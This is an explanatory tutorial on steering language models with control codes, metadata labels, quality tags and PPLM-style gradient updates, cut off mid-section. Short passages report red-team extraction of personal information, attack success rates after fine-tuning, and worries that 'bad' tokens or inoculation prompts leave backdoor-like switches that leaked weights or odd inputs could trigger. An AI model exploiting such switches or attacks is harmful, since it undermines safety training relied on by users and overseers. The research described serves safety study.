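# Steering a pretrained language model with control codes, word lists and classifiers

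## What it means to condition a language model

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. It can generate text by repeatedly drawing a word from those probabilities and adding it to the text. Language models write fluently about almost anything, but users often want text with a particular property, such as a passage about space, a cheerful review or a story that matches a summary. This property is called an *attribute*, written $a$, and generating text that has it is called controlled generation, conditioning or steering. Some methods build the attribute into the model during training, while others impose it later on a *fixed model*, a pretrained model whose weights (the numbers set by training) don't change while it generates text.

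CTRL, a model from Salesforce Research, writes in different styles depending on a label, called a *control code*, at the start of the text. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained the model's 1.63 billion parameters from scratch on 140 GB of text that already contained the codes. Switching codes doesn't change the weights, so CTRL can be mistaken for a method that needs no training. "Plug-and-play" methods start from a model that never saw such labels. PPLM, which gave these methods their name, uses OpenAI's GPT-2 unchanged. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) trained at most a classifier of about 4,000 parameters, compared with GPT-2's 345 million.

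### From logits to text

GPT-2 is small by current standards, which makes it convenient to learn on. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word in 40 GB of text from 8 million web pages (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). It reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 1,024, the most it can take into account at a time (Radford, Wu and colleagues, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019). The text already present when the model makes a prediction is the *prefix*, and a *prompt* is a prefix that a user supplies.

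For each prediction, the model computes many intermediate numbers, called *activations*, which change with the prefix while the weights stay fixed. It then outputs one raw score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with only four candidates to follow "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

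A decoding method then chooses a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, which makes the text generic and often repetitive. Random sampling draws each token according to its probability, but the vocabulary contains so many unlikely tokens that one of them is drawn fairly often and spoils the sentence. Two adjustments are common. *Temperature* is a constant that divides the logits before the softmax (at 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59). *Top-k* sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. OpenAI used top-k for the samples it published, and Dathathri and colleagues used it with k = 10. So most of the GPT-2 text that people have seen comes from a truncated version of the model's distribution. The formulas below describe the full distribution.

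Multiplying the next-token probabilities gives the probability of a whole text $x$ made of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

This is the chain rule of probability, and it is exact because any distribution over sequences factors this way. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" then has probability 0.77, so the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77 ≈ 0.34. The same factorization can be used to score an existing text or to generate a new one by sampling each token in order.

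For a text of any length the product is tiny, so researchers usually report *perplexity*, which averages over tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

In a standard example from Wellesley College lecture slides, a model that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10 on any string of digits. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model. On WikiText-2, a benchmark of Wikipedia articles, Radford and colleagues measured a perplexity of 29.41 for the smallest GPT-2 and 18.34 for the largest. People often use perplexity as a stand-in for fluency, but it is a rough one because the repetitive text that greedy decoding produces is also predictable.

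### Conditions on the beginning and conditions on the whole

Suppose a user wants a text that begins with "The potato". Call that prefix $u$ and let it be $k$ tokens long. The definition of conditional probability gives

$$p(x_{k+1}, \dots, x_n \mid u) = \frac{p(u, x_{k+1}, \dots, x_n)}{p(u)} = \prod_{i=k+1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

The factors for the prefix cancel, leaving a product of probabilities that the model already computes. The user can therefore put "The potato" at the front and let the model continue. This samples exactly from the conditional distribution and requires no computation beyond ordinary sampling.

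All prompting works this way. If the prefix is a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed by "A:", then "Charles" is a likely next token, and "Darwin" is likely after that. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained further on instructions paired with good responses, respond well to a prefix like "Write a cheerful review". GPT-2 had no such training. But even for a tuned model, the prompt only fixes the opening words of the text, and training determines how likely a cheerful review is to follow.

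Some conditions apply to the finished text, such as "the review is positive", "the story matches this summary" or "the line has exactly twelve syllables". None of these fixes any particular token. A positive review can open with a complaint, for example. The model gives probabilities for the next token given the tokens so far, but whether the condition is met depends on text that hasn't been written yet.

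Even fixing words can be a request of this sort if the words come at the end of the text. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) discusses filling a gap between a given opening and a given ending. Conditioning on the opening takes no extra computation, as above. Conditioning on the ending requires adding up the probabilities of all the ways to fill the gap that lead into it. More generally, exact sampling under a whole-text condition requires the *completion probability* at every step, which is the chance that a text begun in this way will have the attribute once the model finishes it. The model does not output this number. With GPT-2's vocabulary there are about $10^{94}$ strings of just 20 tokens, so listing every completion is infeasible, and in general no efficient shortcut is known.

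The LAMBADA benchmark tests whether a model can predict the final word of a passage. Radford and colleagues found that most of GPT-2's wrong predictions were words that could continue the sentence but not end it. The prefix does not contain information about where the sentence will end. They approximated this missing condition with a filter that excluded stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"), which raised accuracy from 52.66% to 63.24% without changing the model's weights.

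### The identity behind steering

What distribution should a steered model sample from? The probability that a text is $x$ and also has attribute $a$ can be written in two ways, $p(x)\,p(a \mid x)$ and $p(a)\,p(x \mid a)$. Setting them equal and dividing by $p(a)$ gives Bayes' rule:

$$p(x \mid a) = \frac{p(x)\,p(a \mid x)}{p(a)} \propto p(x)\,p(a \mid x)$$

The denominator, $p(a) = \sum_x p(x)\,p(a \mid x)$, is the share of the model's texts that have the attribute. It is the same for every $x$, so it only rescales the numerator. The left-hand side is the *exact conditional distribution*.

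The factor $p(x)$ is the fixed model, which measures how plausible the text is. The steering comes from $p(a \mid x)$, the *attribute model*, which measures how well the text matches the attribute. It might be a trained classifier (a *discriminator*) or a score from an unordered word list (a *bag of words*). Using the attribute model alone to steer toward happy text would favor a string of happy adjectives, so $p(x)$ is needed to keep the text plausible.

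To see how they interact, take a model that can write only three reviews, and let the attribute be "positive". (The numbers are invented.)

| Text | $p(x)$ | $p(a \mid x)$ | Product | $p(x \mid a)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The film was fun. | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.475 |
| The film was long. | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | 0.450 |
| The film was dull. | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.075 |

The products add up to 0.20, which is $p(a)$. The "fun" review goes from 10% to 47.5%. The "long" review is still almost as likely, even though the classifier gives it only a 15% chance of being positive. This is because the model writes it six times as often as the "fun" review. Exact conditioning returns texts in the proportions they have among the model's outputs that count as positive, rather than returning the most positive text.

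A user who wants the attribute expressed more strongly needs a different target distribution. One option is to raise $p(a \mid x)$ to a power. In this example, squaring it increases the probability of the "fun" review to 86%, and a power of zero gives back $p(x)$. Nearly all practical methods have a similar strength setting, and turning it up moves the output away from the original model as well as toward the attribute.

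*KL divergence* measures how far. For distributions $q$ and $p$ it is

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x) \ln \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. From the last column of the table to the first column of numbers it is 0.475 ln 4.75 + 0.45 ln 0.75 + 0.075 ln 0.25, or about 0.51 nats. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and the order matters: swapping $q$ and $p$ here gives 0.43.

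PPLM takes its name and this use of Bayes' rule from earlier work on images, in which Nguyen and colleagues paired an image generator with a separate classifier. The other way to get $p(x \mid a)$ is to learn it directly. The chain rule holds for conditional distributions too:

$$p(x \mid a) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, a)$$

*Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines the whole field by this formula. A fixed model like GPT-2 does not provide these factors, because it was not trained with $a$. CTRL provides them for the codes in its training data. After training, a control code is one more token at the front, so conditioning on it takes no more extra work than conditioning on "The potato". Training has turned a condition on the whole text into a condition on the prefix. However, Dathathri and colleagues point out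 that someone has to choose the codes before training begins.

### Four places to intervene

*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides current methods into those that act during training and those that act while the model writes. It divides the second group into prompting, changes to the model's internal state, and decoding. Prompting is prefix conditioning, which needs no further machinery. A method can control an attribute of the finished text at four places, which differ considerably in what they require.

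| Place | Access it requires | What someone must train |
|---|---|---|
| Training data (control codes) | Corpus and weights during training, text only afterwards | The whole language model |
| Activations | Weights | At most a small attribute model |
| Next-token probabilities | Logits at every step | Nothing for a word list, otherwise a classifier or small helper models |
| Choice among whole texts | Text only | Nothing for a word list or fixed rule, otherwise a classifier |

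Whoever builds the model bears the cost of **training**, and users barely notice it. But adding an attribute that the builder did not foresee means paying for training again. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) makes the same criticism of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which change the weights of an existing model. It argues that each new attribute requires more data and another expensive run, which may damage the model's general fluency and diversity.

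Steering through the **activations** doesn't change the weights, but the operator needs them in order to stop the computation partway and alter it, so a service that returns only text is not enough. Before each token, PPLM uses the attribute model to find small changes to the activations that would raise the attribute's score, and makes those changes. Other methods don't need a classifier. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) describes how Turner and colleagues ran a model on two opposing prompts, took the difference between the activations, and used it as a steering direction.

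Prompts change activations too, but Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, under assumptions they regard as practical, that almost surely no prompt reproduces the internal state that activation steering creates. They also illustrated the result on three widely used models. Activation steering is therefore not just a roundabout way of finding a good prompt, and its success is poor evidence that some prompt would do the same.

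Changing the **next-token probabilities** requires less access. The model computes its logits as usual, and the operator changes them before sampling a token. In the four-word example, adding 1 to the logit of "your" raises its probability from 0.15 to 0.32 and lowers the other three. The LAMBADA filter worked this way, using a word list and no training. It is hard to know how much to add, because the attribute belongs to the finished text but the operator adjusts one token at a time.

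**Choosing among whole texts** avoids that difficulty, because the attribute model sees only finished drafts. OpenAI was already doing this by hand in 2019, and reported that a good sample took a few tries and that about half the samples on familiar topics were reasonable. Dathathri and colleagues automate the choice by generating several samples, scoring each with $p(a \mid x)$ and keeping the best. This does not sample exactly from the conditional distribution $p(x \mid a)$. An exact method is to draw texts from $p(x)$, accepting each with probability $p(a \mid x)$, until one is accepted. Each accepted text takes $1/p(a)$ drafts on average, which is five for the three film reviews and a million for an attribute that one text in a million has.

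## Control codes: putting the label into the training data

A model can learn to respond to labels only if its training text has them, and 140 GB of text is too much to label by hand. Keskar and colleagues instead used the source of each text to assign its label, called a control code. They collected Wikipedia articles, books from Project Gutenberg, Amazon reviews, news, posts from 45 Reddit forums, and a large set of web pages. Gutenberg books got the code "Books", posts from r/nosleep got "Horror", and posts from r/legaladvice got "Legal". Some texts also had more specific labels. Amazon reviews come with star ratings, so a user can follow the code "Reviews" with "Rating:" and a number from 1.0 to 5.0. Web pages got the code "Links", followed by the page's address.

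### Training CTRL

The team joined the texts into one long stream and inserted the secondary codes, often at the boundaries between documents. They then cut the stream into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens, each from a single domain, and put the domain's code at the front of every sequence, so even a sequence from the middle of a novel begins with "Books".

Training adjusts the weights to minimize

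$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k}\sum_{i} \ln p(x^k_i \mid x^k_1, \dots, x^k_{i-1}, c^k)$$

where $x^k$ is the $k$-th sequence and $c^k$ is its code. Apart from the code, this is the usual objective for a language model, and nothing in it defines what a code means. The code "Legal" acquires its meaning because words like "landlord" are more common after it, and a model that uses this fact predicts better. One side effect matters later: every training sequence has a code, so CTRL gets no practice at writing without one.

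Training took about two weeks on 256 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips, for 800,000 steps of 1,024 sequences each. The vocabulary has roughly 250,000 tokens, about five times as many as GPT-2's, so a sequence of 256 tokens covers more text than it would for GPT-2.

### What the codes do

The simplest demonstration keeps the prompt fixed and changes the code.

| Code | Prompt | What CTRL wrote |
|---|---|---|
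| Horror | A knife | A stabbing, a scream and a weeping spider |
| Reviews | A knife | Praise for a sharp kitchen knife, with a rating of 4.0 |
| Relationships | My neighbor is | A complaint about neighbors who used to be nice |
| Legal | My neighbor is | A threatened lawsuit over the use of a pool |

CTRL can generate text from control codes alone, without a prompt. Given "Reviews" and a rating of 5.0, it generated a positive review of a hair product, and with a rating of 1.0 it generated a complaint about a flimsy case.

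Web addresses give finer control, because a user can invent new ones that follow the pattern of real ones. Keskar and colleagues made up a CNN address ending in "us-president-meets-british-pm" and changed only the year. The 2007 address produced an article about George W. Bush and Tony Blair, the 2014 address one about Barack Obama and David Cameron, and the 2018 address one about Donald Trump and Theresa May. Blair had left office almost three months before the full date in the first address, September 20, 2007. CTRL had learned which names tend to appear near which dates, rather than who was prime minister on a given date. In another pair of invented addresses, both containing "star-spotted", the CNN address produced an astronomy story and the address for the entertainment site ET Online produced a celebrity sighting.

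Some combinations work even though the training data didn't contain them. The researchers combined the code for a diet forum with the English–German translation format, and CTRL wrote coherent sentences about losing weight, each followed by its German translation. The translation data consisted of shuffled single lines, so the coherence from line to line must have come from the diet forum data. They also combined the code for a politics forum with a French prompt, and CTRL continued in French, although they found no French posts from that forum in the training data.

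These are all individual samples, and the CTRL paper doesn't measure how often a code has the intended effect. Dathathri and colleagues supplied some measurements a few months later, when they compared CTRL with PPLM.

### The repetition penalty

Keskar and colleagues also changed how the next token is chosen. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia. A good model gives "Canberra" the highest probability, but it also gives some to Melbourne and Sydney, so random sampling will sometimes produce a wrong answer. Greedy decoding avoids this, but at the cost of repetition. Their compromise was to decode greedily, or nearly so, while penalizing tokens that have already appeared:

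$$p_i = \frac{\exp\left(\ell_i / (T\,r_i)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\ell_j / (T\,r_j)\right)}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. The factor $r_i$ is $\theta$ if the token has already appeared in the generated text and 1 if it hasn't. The CTRL paper found that $\theta \approx 1.2$ worked well.

At a temperature of 1, two candidate tokens with logits of 12 and 11 have probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. If the first token has already appeared, its logit becomes 12/1.2 = 10. The probabilities swap to 0.27 and 0.73, so greedy decoding picks the second token.

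However, the strength of the penalty depends on the overall level of the logits, which otherwise doesn't affect the probabilities. Logits of 2 and 1 give the same starting probabilities, since softmax depends only on differences, but dividing 2 by 1.2 gives 1.67, which leaves the first token with a probability of 0.66. Dividing a negative logit raises it, for example from −0.5 to −0.42, which makes the repeated token *more* likely. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many people use to run these models, avoids this by multiplying negative logits by $\theta$ instead.

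The penalty doesn't depend on control codes and needs no training, so it works with any model that exposes its logits. But it relies on the model's top-ranked tokens being good ones, as Keskar and colleagues point out.

### Running the codes in reverse

CTRL computes the probability of a text given a code. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives the probability of a code given a text:

$$p(c \mid x) \propto p(x \mid c)\,p(c)$$

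To find which source a sentence most resembles, one runs the model on it once per domain code, multiplies each result by the prior $p(c)$ and ranks the codes. Keskar and colleagues call this source attribution. (GeDi, a later method, uses the same calculation to steer a different model.)

The natural prior is each domain's share of the training data, but the CTRL paper reports that it favored the large domains too heavily. Suppose, as an invented example, that a sentence is four times as probable under "Conspiracy" as under "Links", but "Links" has 99 times as much text. With the data's own proportions, "Conspiracy" gets a weight of 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 and "Links" gets 1 × 0.99 = 0.99, so "Links" wins with 96%. That is a reasonable guess about where the sentence came from, but it mostly reflects the size of the two collections. With a uniform prior, which gives every code the same weight, "Conspiracy"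 wins with 80%, because the ranking then depends only on how probable the sentence is under each code.

The top three sources for "Global warming is a lie." were r/unpopularopinion, r/conspiracy and r/science. Without the full stop, they were r/eli5 (a forum for simple explanations), r/science and r/unpopularopinion. The ranking changes because, by the chain rule, adding a full stop multiplies each domain's score by the probability that the sentence ends there in that domain. A full stop after "lie" is likely on a forum where people state opinions bluntly, but on a forum for explanations the sentence may well go on, perhaps to say who believes it.

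The opposite claim, "Global warming is a real phenomenon", shares several of these sources, and r/science is in the top three for both claims, whether or not they end with a full stop. People assert and dispute a claim in the same places. Attribution therefore measures how closely a text resembles a source, and Keskar and colleagues warn against reading it as a measure of truth.

### Adding a strength setting

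The same warning applies when people use the codes to generate text. The "Wikipedia" code produces text that looks like Wikipedia but may not be accurate. Users can partly get around the fixed list of codes by inventing web addresses. But a code has no strength setting, so a user can ask for "Horror" but can't ask for slightly more of it.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, supplied such a setting with a technique borrowed from image generation, called classifier-free guidance. It runs the model twice for each token, once with the label $c$ and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

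$$q(x_i) \propto p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \left(\frac{p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)}{p(x_i \mid x_{<i})}\right)^{\gamma}$$

where $x_{<i}$ is the text so far. At $\gamma = 0$ the label has no effect, and at $\gamma = 1$ this is ordinary conditioning on the label. Suppose a token has probability 0.10 without the label and 0.20 with it. The ratio is 2, and at $\gamma = 1.5$ the token gets a weight of 0.10 × 2^1.5 ≈ 0.28 before rescaling. By Bayes' rule, the ratio measures how much the token raises the probability that the text has label $c$. So $\gamma$ does the same job as the power on $p(a \mid x)$ in the film-review example, but one token at a time.

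This requires a model that can write without a label, which CTRL was never trained to do. Fan and colleagues left the label empty for 10% of their training text. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters and used $\gamma = 1.5$ for most of their guided samples. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge 50 continuations of prompts about health and history. They concluded that labels for topic and format steer the output effectively, and that a model trained with labels is easier to steer than one trained without them.

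### Web addresses as labels for everything

CTRL used addresses for only part of its data. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) introduced MeCo, a method that puts a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" before every document for the first 90% of training, mainly to make training more efficient. MeCo omits the addresses for the last 10% so that the model also learns to work without them. Without this last phase, a model averaged 50.3 on ten standard tests when it was given no addresses, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training and 56.7 for MeCo. An ordinary model of the same size (1.6 billion parameters) needed 240 billion tokens of text to reach 56.7, while MeCo needed 160 billion.

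MeCo could still be steered after the last phase of training. On a test of common-sense questions, it scored 54.7 with no address in the prompt, 60.9 when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6 when it began with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content. Adding an invented address suited to each of the ten tests raised MeCo's average from 56.7 to 57.2 but left the ordinary model almost unchanged (55.7 to 55.8). The half-point gain is small, given that each model was trained only once, but the comparison suggests that the effect came from training with addresses and not just from the wording of the prompt.

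Replacing each address with a random string improved the test scores just as much as the real addresses did, so telling the model which documents belong together is enough for efficient learning. Readable addresses are more useful for steering, because a user can make up a new one, such as "factquizmaster.com", and expect it to mean something, which isn't possible with random strings.

The evidence for this gain in efficiency is mixed. Fan and colleagues also found that full addresses help. Their model needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary one trained on 100 billion. But the advantage appeared only when the prompt contained five worked examples, with their model averaging 47.8 over nine tests and the ordinary one 46.7. Without examples, the scores were 46.9 and 46.7. MeCo's schedule gave them no improvement over ordinary training, perhaps because their data, model and test software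 were different.

Higuchi and colleagues had found a similar dependence on prompt length in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), using artificial languages whose hidden structure they knew. With a short prompt, a model trained with labels was worse at inferring the hidden context than one trained without them, and it did worse on tasks that depended on this. With a long prompt, it did better than the model trained without labels. The model trained with labels may learn less about how to infer the context because the labels usually supply it.

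The level of detail in the labels also matters. Fan and colleagues found that neither quality scores nor topic labels sped up training. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) traced this to coarse labels. Quality scores rounded to three levels gave an average of 46.6, no better than ordinary training at 46.7, but scores in steps of a tenth gave 47.3. Labels drawn from 576 fixed combinations of topic and format gave 46.7, while free-form descriptions written by a language model gave 47.3. Web addresses alone gave 47.7, and adding fine-grained quality scores to them produced no further gain by the end of training.

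Coarse topic labels steer the model well but don't speed up training, whereas random strings speed up training but are useless for steering.

### Labels for quality

A website's name is an indirect guide to the quality of its text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues labeled quality directly. They scored each sentence or line of code automatically, put a "good" token before those that passed a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest, and trained a model from scratch in the usual way. To generate text, they started from the "good" token. Labeling individual sentences worked much better than labeling whole documents. According to Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), they also set the probability of producing a "bad" token to zero during sampling, so the model couldn't switch to that label partway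 through.

The models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The team tried the method on three goals: avoiding offensive language, not revealing personal information, and following the standard style guide for Python code. On the first goal, the average probability of offensiveness, as judged by a classifier, was 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with the method.

The team also tested filtering, which means discarding the worst documents and training on the rest. Like labeling, filtering greatly reduced bad output, and it did better than labeling on Python style and on a test of writing correct programs. But on two of the three goals, it moved the model further from GPT-3, which served as the standard of general ability, than any other method they tried. The labeled model learns from all the text, including how offensive text works, and then generates from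 only one part of what it has learned.

On personal information, labeling from the start also did better than adding feedback later. The score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with labels throughout training, and 0.0018 for the best model that got feedback only in the second half. The gap was wider when another language model wrote prompts to extract personal information, improving them over ten rounds. The labeled model took all ten rounds to reach the score that the later-trained model reached after one. Even so, the labeled model's score got worse with each round and showed no sign of leveling off.

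All these scores share a weakness, because the same classifier labeled the training text and graded the output. Sentences that are offensive in a way the classifier misses would be labeled "good" in training and counted as successes in the test.

Using only two tokens also discards most of the information in a score. *A library for safety research in conditioning on RLHF tasks*, a post about an open-source tool, describes giving the model the score as a number. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce text that scores well under a model of human preferences.) A small linear function converts the score into a vector the same size as a token's, and the model learns to write text that would get that score. A user could then ask for a score of 2 even if the best training text got 1. This has worked for some models that choose actions in games and robotics,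 but the post has no results for language. Since no training text had a score of 2, the output might be strange rather than better.

### Tags for harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a tag differently, inserting a special warning token at random positions in texts that a classifier had flagged as unsafe. The inserted tokens amounted to 5% of each text's length, and safe text never contained them. Because the warning can appear anywhere, the model learns to predict it, and the probability it assigns to the warning coming next serves as a built-in harm detector.

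The decoding method uses this detector to choose among several candidate texts. At each step, it extends every candidate by one token, discards the half most likely to be followed by the warning, and keeps the most probable of the rest. The model thus serves as its own attribute model, as defined in the previous section, but it judges only the text so far.

The team trained models of 1.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned them on grade-school math problems, and then measured how often harmful requests succeeded. They measured after fine-tuning because even harmless fine-tuning tends to undo safety training.

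| Training text | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus harmful text rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| The above, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The above, plus lessons on why things are harmful | 20.0% |
| The above, plus warning tags | about 8% |

Surprisingly, removing unsafe text made the model less safe (second row). Maini and colleagues' explanation is that a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. This fits Korbak and colleagues' case for labeling bad text instead of deleting it.

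When the tags were added only during fine-tuning, after standard pretraining, attacks succeeded about 30% of the time, compared with 8% when tagging began in pretraining. Part of this difference may come from the rewritten text and the refusals rather than the earlier tagging, because standard pretraining included neither.

### Should bad behavior depend on context or disappear?

On forums about AI alignment, or how to make AI systems behave as intended, people used these results to support a broader argument. A language model learns to imitate all kinds of writers, including cruel and dishonest ones. It may be easier to train the model to imitate those writers only after a certain label, and then never supply the label, than to train it never to imitate them.

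Korbak and colleagues made a version of this case in a LessWrong post with the same title as their paper, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They proposed a "Fresh Start Hypothesis", that learning good behavior is easier than forgetting bad behavior, and noted that it is hard to make large models forget. They also considered it an advantage that the model remains a predictor of text and isn't trained to pursue a reward. They presented these claims as hypotheses and conceded that reinforcement learning probably needs fewer labels to produce a usable assistant. Labels in pretraining might reduce the amount of reinforcement learning needed.

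Roger Dearnaley went further in *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)* ("P(DOOM)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe). He argued that a model can take on many characters depending on context, including context supplied by an attacker, and that making each character safe is very hard. If training teaches the model which behavior is allowed, the operator can block the rest as the model generates each token.

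The most common objection is that this method gives the model a switch for bad behavior. A commenter on Dearnaley's post suggested that a bug or leaked weights could turn it on. Readers of Korbak and colleagues' post asked what their model did after the "bad" token, and the answer was that it tended to write offensive text. The effect was weaker than the token's name suggests, because plenty of harmless text was also labeled "bad". Only about 5% of sentences met the strict threshold for the "good" token. One reader suggested deleting the "bad" token before releasing a model. That would prevent accidents, but the bad behavior would still be in the weights, where a determined person could find it.

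One reader also raised a concern about cost, estimating that scoring all the training text would make training about 10% more expensive, or less with a small classifier. The authors replied that the scores can be reused for later models. Scores are harder to get for attributes that no cheap classifier can detect.

Fine-tuning experiments raised a more technical objection. *Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for an unwanted trait, then leaves it out when the model is used. The instruction works like a "bad" token written in plain language. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the model answered in English but still in capitals. It had linked the Spanish to the instruction and learned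 the capitals as a general habit. A concurrent Anthropic study of the same idea found that longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argued that part of this effect arises because every training example begins with the same words. A model may then tie everything it learns to those words, including good traits. In one experiment, they wanted a model to learn to answer in French but not to be playful, so they trained it with a fixed request for a playful answer. When tested without that request, the model showed less of both traits. In some of their seven setups, an irrelevant fact at the start of each example also suppressed what the model learned, although in one setup it had the opposite effect. Replacing the fixed instruction with thousands of rewordings restored much of the wanted trait, but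 in most setups it restored the unwanted one too. Most of their results come from single training runs, and they couldn't say how much of inoculation's benefit comes from this tying of traits to fixed words. If a model is trained with labels, these results are a reason to test it without them as well.

Some people concluded that models need more context. *Inoculate Everything*, a 2026 forum proposal, would begin every training text with a description of the source and its reliability, followed by a token that users can't type. It reports no experiments yet and lists several ways the idea could fail. If bad behavior is common enough in some kind of training text, a model may learn to behave badly whenever it sees that kind of text, whatever the description says. A model that a few words can steer toward anything is also risky. Another 2026 study, *Inoculation Adapters Improve Upon Inoculation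 Prompting*, replaces the training instruction with a small removable set of weights, in part because instructions can leave "surprising backdoors", where unexpected inputs bring out the unwanted trait.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to dangerous knowledge. During pretraining, the method confines this knowledge to separate modules, which an operator can switch on for trusted users and off for everyone else. Control codes instead use the same weights for every mode, and only the prefix determines which mode a user gets.

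## Steering with gradients from a word list or classifier

Control codes work only if the training text contained them, and GPT-2's training text did not. PPLM steers GPT-2 without them by adjusting its activations before each token to raise an attribute score. The score comes from a word list or a small classifier that the user supplies.

### One token, step by step

GPT-2 is a transformer, a stack of layers in which each token draws information from the tokens before it. For every token, each layer stores two lists of numbers, a *key* and a *value*. The key determines how much weight later tokens give to this one, and the value is the information they take from it. Earlier text can affect a prediction only through these stored pairs, so they are the only activations Dathathri and colleagues alter. They write $H_t$ for all the pairs stored by step $t$.

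Suppose the text so far is "The potato" and the attribute is science. The next token takes six steps:

1. GPT-2 runs forward on the text so far and produces next-token probabilities.
2. The attribute model turns the result into a score, $\log p(a \mid x)$.
3. A backward pass computes the gradient of the score. For each stored number, this gives the rate at which the score would rise if the number increased.
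4. The program moves all the stored numbers a small distance in the direction of the gradient. It then repeats the first three steps with the altered numbers, for a total of 3 to 10 updates.
5. GPT-2 runs forward once more, using the altered pairs, and produces new next-token probabilities.
6. The program mixes these with the original probabilities and draws a token.

The altered pairs stay in storage, so later tokens build on them and the text drifts gradually toward the attribute. Each update follows the rule

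$$\Delta H_t \leftarrow \Delta H_t + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla \log p(a \mid H_t + \Delta H_t)}{\lVert \nabla \log p(a \mid H_t + \Delta H_t)\rVert^{\gamma}}$$

where $\Delta H_t$ is the total change so far, starting from zero at each token, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The denominator adjusts for the length of the gradient, separately in each layer. With $\gamma = 1$, every step has length $\alpha$, whether the gradient is steep or shallow. (This $\gamma$ has nothing to do with the guidance strength in the previous section.)

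With three updates, a token takes at least four forward passes and three backward passes. GPT-2 alone needs one forward pass.

### Scoring a topic with a word list

The simplest attribute model adds up the next-token probabilities of the words $w_1, \dots, w_k$ on a list and takes the logarithm:

$$\log p(a \mid x) = \log \left( \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_{t+1}[w_i] \right)$$

The list for space has 18 words, including "planet", "orbit" and "astronaut". If their probabilities add up to 0.002, the score is −6.2, and if steering raises the sum to 0.02, the score rises to −3.9. This method requires no training, but the formula gives the probability that the next token is on the list, which is only a stand-in for the probability that the finished text is about space.

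This score is highest when every token is a listed word, but the goal is for a listed word to appear at least once in the passage. For word lists, the researchers therefore changed the denominator of the update rule from the current gradient length to the largest one seen so far in the text. This makes the updates smaller at positions where a listed word would be out of place.

Steering also makes related words more likely, even if they aren't on the list. In one science sample, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before the first listed word, "laws". The gradient changes the model's internal representation of the text, and that representation affects many words at once.

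### Scoring sentiment with a classifier

A word list describes sentiment poorly because a positive review can contain many negative words, so PPLM uses a single-layer classifier instead. The classifier takes the activations that GPT-2 uses to compute its logits, averages them over all the tokens so far, and turns the average into a probability for each class. According to Uber's *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), it has 1,025 parameters per class. It can be this small because it builds on GPT-2's representation of the text, and because recognizing positive writing is easier than producing it. It was trained on film reviews but also steered texts that began with "The potato" or "The country".

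The classifier should account for the next token, which the program hasn't drawn yet. Drawing a token is a discrete choice, so it has no gradient. PPLM avoids the draw by feeding GPT-2 an average of all the tokens' input vectors, weighted by their probabilities. If "good" and "bad" each had a probability of one half, GPT-2 would receive a vector halfway between them, which doesn't correspond to any word. Dathathri and colleagues call the resulting estimate biased, and the approach greedy because it considers only one token ahead.

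### Keeping the text fluent

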